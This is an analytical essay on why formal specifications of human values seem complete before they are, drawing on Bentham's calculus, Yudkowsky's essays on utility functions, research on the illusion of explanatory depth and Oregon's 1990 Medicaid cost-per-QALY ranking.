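# Why formal specifications of human values look complete before they are, and how they fail

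## What does it mean to formalise human values, and when would the job be done?

To formalise a value is to state it so exactly that someone can apply the statement without further judgement about what its author meant. "Treat people fairly" is not formal, because two people who accept it may still disagree about what it requires. "Serve people in the order in which they arrived" comes much closer. Philosophers, legislators, economists, health officials and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to formalise some part of what people care about, and a few have tried to formalise all of it. A criterion is an exact test or score meant to determine which acts or outcomes are better, permitted or required. A specification is the whole set of criteria, rules and definitions that someone offers as a statement of some values.

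The best-known attempt to formalise human values is a calculation proposed by Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English jurist associated with the beginnings of utilitarianism. Bentham held that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he explained how to add them up. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, Bentham added fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind follow), purity (the chance that none of the opposite kind do) and, where the act affects several people, extent (how many it affects). The user of the method values each pleasure and pain that the act causes one person, both at first and later, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. He then repeats this for everyone else affected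 and adds up the results.

Bentham's method for calculating pleasure and pain sounds routine, but it requires a measure of intensity, which Bentham himself later called "not susceptible of precise expression", according to Warke (2000) in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*. Bentham claimed that the other circumstances could be expressed precisely. Warke illustrates the method with two friends, Ben and Geri, who can visit an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which religious authorities have condemned, or a smaller one of Ansel Adams's. Each visit has an amount of each pleasure and pain, which is how long it should last, discounted for uncertainty and delay. Each friend also has an intensity weight for each pleasure and pain.

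| | Mapplethorpe | Adams | Ben's weight | Geri's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of the eye | 12 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pleasure of company | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Pain of impiety | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Ben gets 6.8 from Mapplethorpe and 9 from Adams; Geri gets 7.2 and 6. The totals are 14 and 15, so they should see Adams. But Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one requires putting two people's weights on a common scale, and it doesn't specify how. Warke makes each person's weights sum to 1, counting Ben's aversion as a negative weight. If the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1 instead, Ben's scores halve while Geri's stay the same. The totals become 10.6 and 10.5, so the friends should see Mapplethorpe.

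A ranked list of duties needs no arithmetic. John Stuart Mill wrote that if morality has several basic principles, there should be a "determinate order of precedence" among them (quoted in Carrabes, 2024, *Anti-Codifiability in Normative Ethics*). Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, report such an order from three doctors: justice, then non-maleficence (not causing harm), then autonomy, then beneficence (preventing harm and doing good). If a higher item always takes priority, the smallest gain in justice outweighs any amount of harm, which the doctors presumably did not mean. Decades earlier, the US state of Oregon had used a formula to rank medical treatments, on a far larger scale than any list of duties.

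Economists use a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Warke sets out the two assumptions behind it. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, a person prefers one, prefers the other or is exactly indifferent. They are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the list of outcomes is finite, these two assumptions are enough to rank and number them all. A utility function can therefore compare every pair of outcomes on its list, but only because it assumes that preferences are complete. Warke doubts that they are. He thinks people dither because they have no exact rate of exchange between one kind of pleasure and another.

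Lastly, values can be formalised as a written code. Bentham spent much of his life on what he called the pannomion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) describes as a complete body of law based on the principle of utility, with penal, civil, procedural and constitutional parts.

### Three meanings of "objective"

People who write specifications usually want them to be objective, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. The historian Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, calls its ordinary usage "hopelessly but revealingly confused". She distinguishes objectivity about the ultimate structure of the world from suppressing judgement and from removing individual quirks. Greenawalt (1992), in *Law and Objectivity*, draws similar distinctions in law, separating whether legal rules give determinate answers from how law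 relates to the morality of the surrounding culture.

Three meanings of "objective" matter most for a criterion of value. The criterion may be true whatever anyone thinks. It may be uniform, so that everyone who applies it to the same case reaches the same verdict. Or it may rest on public measurement, so that anyone can check the facts that go into it. Public measurement alone can settle a fact without settling a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a day in Durham that may feel hot to a local and cold to a Mexican visitor, though both accept that it was 21°C. They could still disagree about whether it was a good day for a picnic.

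A specification can easily have some of these properties without the others. The Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic rather than politically negotiated. The index is public, and two officials with the same figures should compute the same increase. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Julian Reiss points out that using such an index means assuming that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her. That is a contestable ethical claim, and the precision of the index is no evidence for it. Similarly, if the rule were that the person of higher rank is right in any dispute, everyone could check rank and get the same answer, but hardly anyone would think this made the answer true.

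A standard can rest on public facts, or be true whatever anyone thinks, and still be applied differently by different people. Two judges told to set a "reasonable" maintenance payment may well choose different sums, even when both work from public facts in the parents' tax returns. "Do not be cruel" may be true regardless of opinion, but no instrument measures cruelty and people disagree about borderline cases. Bentham claimed that utility, unlike "natural justice" and similar phrases, rested on verifiable facts of pleasure and pain. Even if he was right, two users of his calculus who estimate intensity differently will get different totals.

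The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Objectivity and the Rule of Law*, by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, describes his view that most legal norms depend on the attitudes of officials collectively, but not on those of any one person. A driver cannot abolish a speed limit by disbelieving in it, but the limit would lapse if all the judges and officials stopped treating it as law. A specification of values that a committee adopts can be partly objective in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether the committee chose well.

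Uniformity and public measurement often stand in for truth. The historian Theodore Porter, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that officials turn to numbers when they lack the standing to defend their own judgement. Uniform rules help because the public then doesn't have to trust the official. Daston adds that demanding knowledge that anyone can share may, at the extreme, sacrifice some depth or accuracy. A committee may therefore have good reason to prefer a criterion it knows is slightly wrong, but it should remember years later that the criterion was a compromise.

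### Wrong, silent or in conflict

A central case is an ordinary example of the kind that someone based a rule on. An edge case is very different from these, because features that normally occur together no longer do. Osman and d'Inverno illustrate this with a model in which a general value such as fairness branches into narrower ideas and ends in properties that a computer can check. For a mutual-aid app, the property might be that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That is an adequate test of fairness among neighbours who can all give and receive help. A community that supports older people is an edge case, because its older members need help but mostly cannot volunteer in return. If that community adopts the app, the test marks them as unfair.

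That is a wrong verdict. A specification can also give no verdict, or two verdicts that conflict. Ratti and Rodríguez, in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, state the logic of silence and conflict exactly. For one action in one set of circumstances, let *F* mean that the system contains a norm forbidding it and *P* that the system contains a norm permitting it. The system is complete for that action if at least one of *F* and *P* holds, and consistent if they do not both hold. It is silent if neither holds and in conflict if both do, so it cannot be silent and in conflict about the same action in the same circumstances. A large specification can still be silent about some cases and in conflict about others.

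Ratti and Rodríguez also note that "permitted" can mean either that the system contains no prohibition or that it contains an actual permission. The two coincide only where the system is complete and consistent. The distinction matters for the common catch-all clause that allows whatever the rules do not forbid. The clause gives every case a verdict, but it also allows the cases the drafters overlooked, without anyone having considered whether they should be allowed.

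Conflicts can stay hidden for a long time because most rules are conditional and clash only when their conditions hold at the same time. Suppose a clinic requires staff to keep patients' secrets and also to warn anyone whose life is in danger. Staff can follow both rules until a patient tells a nurse in confidence that he means to kill his brother. A drafter who tested the rules one at a time would have missed the conflict. Completeness by itself also means little. As Ratti and Rodríguez observe, a contradictory system is trivially complete, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including every possible answer to every question.

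Wrong verdicts are harder to find than silences or conflicts, since the specification may be working exactly as written. Legal theorists who follow the Argentine scholars Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin call this an axiological gap, meaning that the law has a solution for the case but the solution is bad. *Normative Gaps, Defeasibility and Judicial Creation* applies the idea to a surrogacy case that Argentina's Supreme Court decided in 2024. Article 562 of the civil code makes the person who gives birth a parent of a child born through assisted reproduction. This rule suits an ordinary fertility patient but fits badly when a woman carries a child for others and nobody, including her, intends her to be its mother.

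Calling that verdict wrong requires a value judgement from outside the code. *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* (2006) goes further and holds that axiological gaps are not objective properties of a legal system, since they depend on what its interpreters value. Poggi (2022), in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems*, objects that a reader must interpret a legal text before she can even say where it is silent. Her point has less force against a formula than against a statute, though somebody still has to decide what the formula's variables refer to. Software engineering has a similar division between formal checks and judgements of value. Zowghi and Gervasi describe checks for inconsistency and incompleteness in software requirements, but hold that these properties must still be linked to the customer's view of correctness. A program can meet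 a complete and consistent list of requirements and still be of no use to the customer.

Fixing one kind of miss can also create another. Carrabes starts with the rule "do not inflict harm", but self-defence is an exception. Carrabes then narrows the rule to a ban on torture, still finds exceptions, and narrows it again to a ban on torture purely for one's own enjoyment. This last version may hold without exception, but it leaves nearly every practical question about harm unanswered.

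### Counting cases and counting stakes

A specification's coverage is the share of cases on which it gives an acceptable verdict. Apparent coverage is that share among the cases its authors considered. Actual coverage is the share among all the cases to which people will apply the specification, with each case weighted by what is at stake. A case counts as a miss if the specification gives a wrong verdict, no verdict or conflicting verdicts.

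Suppose we apply a criterion to 1,000 cases. Of these, 990 are ordinary, with a stake of 1 each, and 10 are rare, with a stake of 1,000 each, so the total stake is 990 + 10,000 = 10,990. If the criterion is right on every ordinary case and wrong on every rare one, it is right on 99% of cases, but those cases carry only 990 of the 10,990 total stake, or about 9%. An author who had thought only about ordinary cases would estimate its coverage at 100%.

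Suppose a second criterion is right on all 10 rare cases and wrong on 99 of the ordinary ones. It scores worse than the first by count, at 90.1%, but far better when cases are weighted by stakes, at about 99.1%. One rare case carries slightly more weight here than all 990 ordinary cases together, so correcting a single rare error raises the weighted score more than correcting every ordinary case could.

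The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the choice of 1,000. With a stake of 10 for each rare case, the first criterion would score about 91% by stakes and cause little concern. Stakes are also value judgements. Two people who agree on every verdict may still disagree about coverage because one thinks a wrongful death is a thousand times worse than a wrongful delay and the other thinks no such ratio exists. The weighted figure is still useful, since anyone who uses an unweighted one is also making a value judgement by treating all errors as equally important.

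### What "done" could mean

Someone who calls a specification of human values finished may mean one of three things: that it is right in every possible case, however far-fetched; that it is right in every case that will arise; or that it works well enough to avoid disaster, with errors that people can live with and correct. Disputes about formal ethics often depend on which of these each side means. One bizarre thought experiment is enough to refute the first claim, but it counts against the second only if something like it will happen. Ten years of smooth operation are some evidence for the second claim, provided the future resembles those years, but very little evidence for the first.

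The philosopher John McDowell doubts that ethics can be codified, and his doubt bears most directly on the ambition to cover every possible case. Kramer raises a different problem for that ambition, holding that any working legal system, even one whose norms include the correct moral principles, will face questions that have no determinately correct answer. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this claim needs more argument. If Kramer is right, and if ethics resembles law in this respect, a specification can at most give correct answers to the questions that have them.

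Whether a specification is right on every case that will arise depends on the world as much as on the text. When a new community took up the mutual-aid rule, the same rule applied to different people. A drafter who aims at this standard is therefore forecasting who will use the specification and for what, and ought to defend that claim as a forecast.

Bentham talked of exactness but often settled for less. He did not expect anyone to run the full calculation before every moral judgement or act of legislation, and offered it as a model that actual reasoning should approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that his assumption that people act from self-interest would suffice for every practical purpose in politics even if it held in only a bare majority of cases. This standard counts cases without weighing their importance, so it is safe only if the exceptions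 do not include most of what is at stake. His plan for the courts was more cautious. Judges were to apply the code strictly, but a judge with the proper authority could suspend a law where utility demanded it, until the legislature decided. This provision makes sense only if he expected even a finished code to go wrong occasionally.

Some AI researchers set no end point for the job. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and they define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. They also complain that guidelines too often describe values in vague language that developers are left to interpret. Treating alignment as ongoing fits the evidence that the meaning of a value shifts from one community to the next. But a developer still has to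 decide whether a system's specification is good enough at the time of release, and this definition gives no standard for that decision.

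## Why does a draft look complete to its author?

The person who writes a specification often also decides whether it is ready. He has usually looked for problems and found few, but this is weak evidence that the draft is complete, because the way people write criteria tends to hide the gaps from the author in particular.

### Testing a rule on the cases it came from

Suppose a hospital committee wants a rule about consent. Its members recall six complaints, each about a surgeon operating on a conscious adult who had refused. They write "no treatment without the patient's signed agreement" and check it against the six complaints. The rule forbids all six operations, so its apparent coverage is 100%.

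The draft was bound to forbid all six operations, because the committee would have kept rewriting it until it did. At least two other rules would also have forbidden them: "no treatment that the patient has refused" and "no treatment that the patient would not want". The three rules give different results if an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no papers and a ruptured spleen. The signature rule forbids the operation that would save him. The refusal rule allows it, and the third rule requires the doctors to find out what he would want. The committee can't tell from the six complaints which rule it meant, because in every one the patient had not signed, had refused the operation and did not want it.

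Checking a rule against its source cases still catches slips of wording. Passing the check is better evidence for the rule if the rule is short and the cases are varied, since a short rule had more chances to fail than one with a separate exception for each case. The committee could also invent cases, but these would come from the same memories as the real ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes a further problem in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007): instead of looking for fatal objections, an author may search dutifully and turn up only questions they can already answer. Cases from someone who had no part in the drafting are a better test, though how many the committee would need is a statistical question.

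### Words that the reader completes

The committee's rule contains the word "agreement". Everyone on the committee knows that a signature doesn't count as agreement if the patient was heavily sedated, or if a nurse told him the form was for the car park, but the rule mentions neither case. A member who imagines applying the rule will exclude such signatures herself without noticing, and will then think that the rule excludes them.

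In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky gives the example of the instruction "Get my mother out of that burning building!" From years of conversations, he had the impression that people take such an instruction to include every motive that would guide a human rescuer. A firefighter knows without being told that the mother should come out alive, and that he shouldn't throw other residents off the ladder to reach her sooner. Leaving this out rarely matters between people, because the listener would have wanted the same things anyway, but it matters a great deal if someone has to apply the words mechanically, which formalising them was supposed to make possible.

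People also fill in the meaning of the same word differently. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion all count as harmful. Two people who approve the rule "do no harm" may hold firm and opposite views on all three, yet each will find the rule clear. Readers disagree even about what "no vehicles in the park" covers. So several reviewers may all call a draft clear while interpreting it differently. The author would learn more by asking each of them separately to judge the same hard case, although reviewers with similar backgrounds may all fill the gaps in the same way.

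### Values that nobody thought to list

A missing value is harder for a critic to spot than a bad rule, because there is no line in the draft to point to. Heylighen illustrates this with the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug his loved ones. Midas would presumably have named both wishes if anyone had asked, but nothing had ever threatened them, so he had no reason to think of them as values. In Heylighen's view, most human values are implicit in this way. People rely on them without being aware of it, so they can't state them fully.

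Experiments have found something similar. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had already made. Each student then ticked the objectives that were relevant to her on a master list and matched them with her own list. The researchers repeated this with executive MBA students, and again with students who were looking for a summer internship. One of the researchers had also interviewed 12 executives of a new company, Seagate Software, about its aims and merged their answers into a single list.

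| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Average number each person listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Aims of Seagate Software | 12 | 39 (merged list) | 14.2 |

Students often left out objectives that they considered important. Among the full-time students, 71% had left out at least one of the five that they then ranked highest. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had not listed the one they ranked first. The internship students still missed more than half of their objectives after a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the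 missed objectives 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

Because ticking a box is easy, Bond and colleagues checked whether students were calling everything important by adding a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so they were not. The list may still have made some objectives matter to them that hadn't mattered before. The researchers also concede that they have no direct evidence that the omissions would lead to worse decisions. The studies looked at personal and business decisions, not moral codes, but a moral code has to cover far more situations than one summer internship, and it would be surprising if people listed their values more completely for the harder task.

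The students recognised what they had left out by reading a list, whereas Midas had to see his wish go wrong. A later paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), tested other prompts. People produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given the names of categories to think about, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Showing people sample objectives helped less.

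Both prompts would take a drafter little effort, but they depend on somebody knowing the categories. The 12 managers at Seagate agreed that the merged list represented what the company wanted, though only one of them had named more than half of it. An aim that all 12 had overlooked would be missing from that list too.

### Arguing backwards from approved results

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* is about people who believe they have found one principle from which all other values follow. Some of them want to program it into a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky points out that a utility function doesn't have to be simple, because it can have any number of terms. He argues that humans have many separate values. For example, a mother does not love her daughter because she has worked out that doing so serves some other value. If a superintelligence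 served every human value except one, the result could still be terrible. His example is an AI that gives people everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives. Anyone who proposes a single principle therefore has to explain how it protects every other human value.

Suppose someone proposes that an AI should maximise complexity, and a critic asks what will happen to a mother's love. The advocate answers that the AI will see how complex the relationship between parent and child is, and will therefore encourage mothers to love their children. Yudkowsky objects that the AI would keep looking for something more complex. The advocate stopped looking because he already approved of the result.

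Yudkowsky also checks which value the advocate uses to justify the other. Someone who valued complexity above everything would say that a mother's love matters only because it adds complexity, and that it would stop mattering if the relationship became simple. The advocate instead recommends complexity because it would protect a mother's love, which means that love is what he values. Yudkowsky thinks people argue in this direction because an attractive consequence makes a principle more persuasive, whereas hardly anyone would favor complexity after hearing that their children matter only as a source of it.

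Someone who argues like this will find his principle more convincing the more he tests it. When a critic brings up friendship, justice or music, the advocate finds that each is complex and counts it as a success. But he knew the right answer before he started and could have found a path to it from almost any principle. Yudkowsky concludes that only a person's morality itself can reliably reproduce all the decisions it would lead to, and that any substitute will need an endless series of patches. His account of how advocates fool themselves doesn't depend on this strong claim about the complexity of human values.

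The point about stopping early is more useful to someone writing a criterion, because he can act on it. He can look for whatever scores highest on his criterion, rather than for something he likes that scores well, and see whether he can accept it. The test of direction is less decisive. It shows what an advocate cares about, but he might care about the wrong thing and still have found a correct principle. The test can also lead us to mistake evidence for motive. Physicists count it in favour of a theory of gravity that it gives the right orbit for Mercury, but that doesn't mean Mercury is all they care about. An advocate of complexity could likewise cite a mother's love as a known result that his theory gets right. But the result would have to follow from the theory, and in Yudkowsky's example it does not.

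Some people also pass the test of direction easily. The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on the essay, found it plausible that happiness is the only thing that is good for people in itself. Someone who believes this can readily say that a mother's love is good only so far as it makes lives happier. Ord objected that Yudkowsky had shown at most that people do not aim only at happiness, whereas utilitarians hold that happiness is what makes a life go better, whatever the person aims at. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, that he regarded this as a moral decision, and that he saw no reason to defer to a theory that implied otherwise. Ord called the argument a draw, with one intuition on each side, which seems fair. Although Ord took the principle seriously as philosophy, he had strong reservations about putting happiness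 into an AI, given his own uncertainty and the harm a mistake could do.

Yudkowsky blames some of these errors on haste. He quotes Norman Maier, who advised people not to propose solutions until they had discussed the problem "as thoroughly as possible without suggesting any". He also quotes Robyn Dawes, who often used this rule with groups and found, from experience rather than an experiment, that they were most apt to propose solutions immediately when the problem was very tough. The advice suits the drafting of values, because once somebody has said "complexity", people tend to discuss what complexity can explain. One commenter saw no good way to work on the problem without some preliminary solutions, and suggested proposing several radically different ones so that none would dominate. The internship study gives some reason to doubt that longer discussion is enough, since people still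 left half the objectives off the list after a week of thought. Maier's advice would probably work better if the group also used prompts from outside.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

A drafter stops looking for gaps when he feels that he understands his criterion. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, discusses the idea that people use this feeling as a signal that they know enough to stop. The signal is useful because complete understanding is rarely worth the time it would take, but people often get it too early.

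The best-known evidence for this comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who reported an "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they rated their initial knowledge again after each stage, and the ratings fell each time. Many were shocked by how little they knew.

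Other researchers later calculated from two of the original studies that the illusion was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49). It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the basic finding for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Expertise may not protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works.

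Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Some participants may therefore have answered an easier question at the start than at the end, so the fall in ratings would exaggerate how much they had misjudged their own understanding. But a drafter can make the same substitution, assuming he knows what his criterion will do because he knows what it is for.

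Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) extended this work from devices to public policy. They reported that asking people to explain in detail how a policy works weakened the illusion and made their attitudes more moderate, while asking for the reasons behind their preferences had neither effect. The finding about moderation has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. FORRT's replication atlas, an online record of repeated studies, lists another failed replication from 2023. So explaining a policy seems to expose gaps in people's understanding, but they may still hold on to their position, and the same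 may be true of someone explaining a moral principle they wrote.

These experiments tested people's understanding of devices and, in the follow-up work, mostly policies. None tested moral theories, so extending the results to them is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that the illusion is weaker for procedures, and a rule for deciding cases looks rather like a procedure. But a drafter who calls a criterion complete is claiming that he can follow its steps and also that he knows what it implies in circumstances he has not considered. Such knowledge is close to what Ylikoski means by understanding, the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

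Two of the causes Keil has proposed also seem to apply. One is that people seldom have to produce full explanations, so they have little record of past failures to learn from. Most people who use the word "fair", for example, have never had to write out what it requires. The other is that people don't know in advance what a finished explanation would look like, which makes it hard to test themselves. Ylikoski suggests, as a hypothesis, that scientists are worse off here than Keil's participants, because they have no correct expert answer to compare with their own. Moral philosophers don't have one either. But Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports the view that scientists may have gaps in their understanding much like those of laypeople, and observes that science somehow works anyway.

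### When the judgement should give way

When a principle conflicts with a judgement, sometimes the judgement is wrong. One commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* recommends compressing one's personal morality into the fewest explicit values possible, then looking for where the short version gets that morality wrong. He often finds that his morality should change instead. For example, a father might write down that he believes in equal pay for equal work, then realise that he pays his son more than his daughter for mowing the same lawn. He should raise her pay rather than add an exception for sons.

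Another commenter compares moral theory to physics. Because measurements are noisy, physicists accept a simple law that passes near the data points over a complicated curve that passes through them all. If people's moral judgements are also noisy, a specification that reproduced every judgement would reproduce the errors too. This is a good reply to the argument that no simple principle can be right because people value many different things. Utilitarians know that people pursue many things besides happiness or welfare, but think they are sometimes mistaken to do so.

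But nobody can check a judgment about cruelty or fairness with a better instrument, as physicists can with a measurement. Fitting a simple law also removes errors only if they point in different directions, so a prejudice shared by everyone on a committee will look like a solid result. The reply is also dangerous because it lets someone with a bad draft dismiss every counterexample as noise.

There is no mechanical way to tell whether to revise the principle or the judgement, but it helps to ask whether the person still holds the judgement after thinking about the reasons for the principle. The father does not, and he is probably embarrassed. But the hospital committee will still want the surgeon to save the unconscious man, however long it thinks about why signatures matter.

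It also helps if the author writes down his own verdict on each new case, and how sure he is of it, before applying the draft. If the draft then contradicts a verdict he was sure of, he may still side with the draft, but he won't be able to tell himself that he agreed with it all along. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends formal modelling and preregistration (writing down predictions before seeing the data) as ways for scientists to find out how much they don't understand. Formalising a value can help in the same way, because an exact rule gives verdicts that its author can't quietly adjust.

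## What happened when Oregon ranked medical treatments by formula?

In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked well over a thousand medical treatments by a formula that combined their cost, their effects and the results of a public survey. The commission that produced the ranking rejected it almost at once. Oregon then spent decades repairing its method, leaving an unusually full record of the results its officials could not accept and the changes they made.

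The project grew out of a budget decision. In 1987 the state legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for prenatal care and basic care for children. Later that year a seven-year-old with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant, although he was not medically eligible for one when he died. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes the response of John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, who wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and save money by dropping the least effective treatments. A 1989 law created a commission of 11 people to rank treatments. The legislature would then draw a line across the list, and Medicaid would pay only for treatments above it.

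The law called for a list running "from the most important to the least important" and gave the commission little guidance on how to write one, according to a 1992 evaluation of the plan by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research agency of the US Congress. The evaluation appears in Terdal (2024), *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

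### Cost per year of healthy life

The commission paired each condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix, and gave every pair a score:

score = *C* ÷ (*NB* × *D*)

*C* is the cost of the treatment in dollars. *NB*, the net benefit, is the gain in quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and *D* is the number of years the benefit lasts. Multiplying *NB* by *D* gives the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the treatment adds. One QALY is a year in perfect health or its equivalent, such as two years at a quality of 0.5. The score is therefore the cost per QALY, and the treatment with the lowest score ranks first.

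The quality-of-life figures came from a telephone survey, which the Office of Technology Assessment (1992) describes in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*. Interviewers made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews. They asked people to rate six limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health), imagining each problem as permanent. Each problem's weight was the average loss in rating compared with the best state of health. Groups of clinicians then estimated how many patients would be dead, healthy or in between after five years, with and without treatment.

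The OTA works through one example, surgery for chronic infection of the middle ear.

| State after five years | Quality of life | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation and trouble thinking clearly | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |

Multiplying each share by its quality of life and adding the results gives 0.7211 without surgery and 0.9621 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The operation cost $1,500, and its benefit would last 69 years, the rest of a child's expected life. The score is $1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69), or about $90 per QALY.

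The 15% looks wrong. Chronic ear infections can have dangerous complications, but it is hard to believe that they kill about one in seven untreated patients within five years. The commission does not seem to have believed it either. In 1991 it defined a fatal condition as one that kills at least 1% of untreated patients, and it classed this one as nonfatal. If we assume that nobody in either group dies and count those patients as healthy, the net benefit falls to 0.101 and the score rises to about $215. Changing one doubtful estimate can therefore more than double the apparent cost of a year of healthy life.

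### Dental caps and appendicitis

According to Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, the 1990 list ranked dental caps about as high as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy can kill. The caps were for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp, which is painful but rarely fatal.

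Invented figures show how such a tie can arise. Suppose removing an appendix costs $7,500 and gives a young adult 50 more years in perfect health, while a tooth cap costs $150 and raises quality of life by 0.1 for ten years. The operation adds 50 QALYs and the cap adds one, so each costs $150 per QALY. The state could buy one operation or 50 caps for the same money, and the formula counts those options as equally good.

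A tie like this would be harmless if Medicaid paid for both treatments. But the legislature had to draw its line somewhere, and a small difference in score could put caps above it and appendectomies below. Perry and Hotze (2011) mention this possibility in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*. The commissioners decided that the list did not capture people's priorities and never sent it to the legislature. Refusing to treat appendicitis would have been reason enough to reject the list, however sensibly it ranked the other treatments.

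### Was the formula wrong, or the data?

The health policy researcher David Hadorn blamed the formula, arguing that cost-effectiveness leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's wish to prioritize treating life-threatening illness even when the same money would produce more health elsewhere. Others, including the physician David Eddy, blamed Oregon's data and the way the commission applied the method. If Hadorn was right, the commissioners would have objected to the list even if the data had been accurate and the method applied correctly.

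The data had many flaws. The commission gave each treatment the midpoint of one of 14 cost ranges instead of its actual cost, and grouped different diseases together if it thought their costs and outcomes were similar. Some of the survey weights were also strange. A bad burn over large areas of the body took 0.372 off a person's quality-of-life score, while stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took off 0.370. People may have rated stomach trouble so harshly because they had to imagine having it for ever. Wearing glasses took off 0.055, slightly more than having to stay in a hospital or nursing home. The survey also gave a weight of 0.123 to being on prescribed medicine or a prescribed diet, but the commissioners changed it to zero, partly because they did not consider taking medicine a serious problem.

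*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) measured how closely Oregon's lists matched two cost-effectiveness rankings, one from published economic studies and one from Oregon's own data. The measure was rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Oregon's list | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
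|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The commission applied its formula almost perfectly in 1990, but the resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with economists' published cost-effectiveness findings. This weakens Hadorn's case, because the commissioners never saw the list that good cost-effectiveness data would have produced. The 1991 list, which the commissioners arranged mostly by category and by hand, agreed better with the published studies than the formula's ranking had. Those studies contain errors, so the low correlation doesn't prove that Oregon was wrong about any particular treatment. But if the formula's ranking and the studies had both been roughly accurate, they should have agreed much more.

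Better data would not have removed every objectionable tie. Baron and Ubel imagine one treatment that costs $100 and adds 0.01 QALYs, and another that costs $10,000 and adds 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so the formula ranks them equally even if these figures are exact, and someone who thinks the second treatment should come first disagrees with the formula itself.

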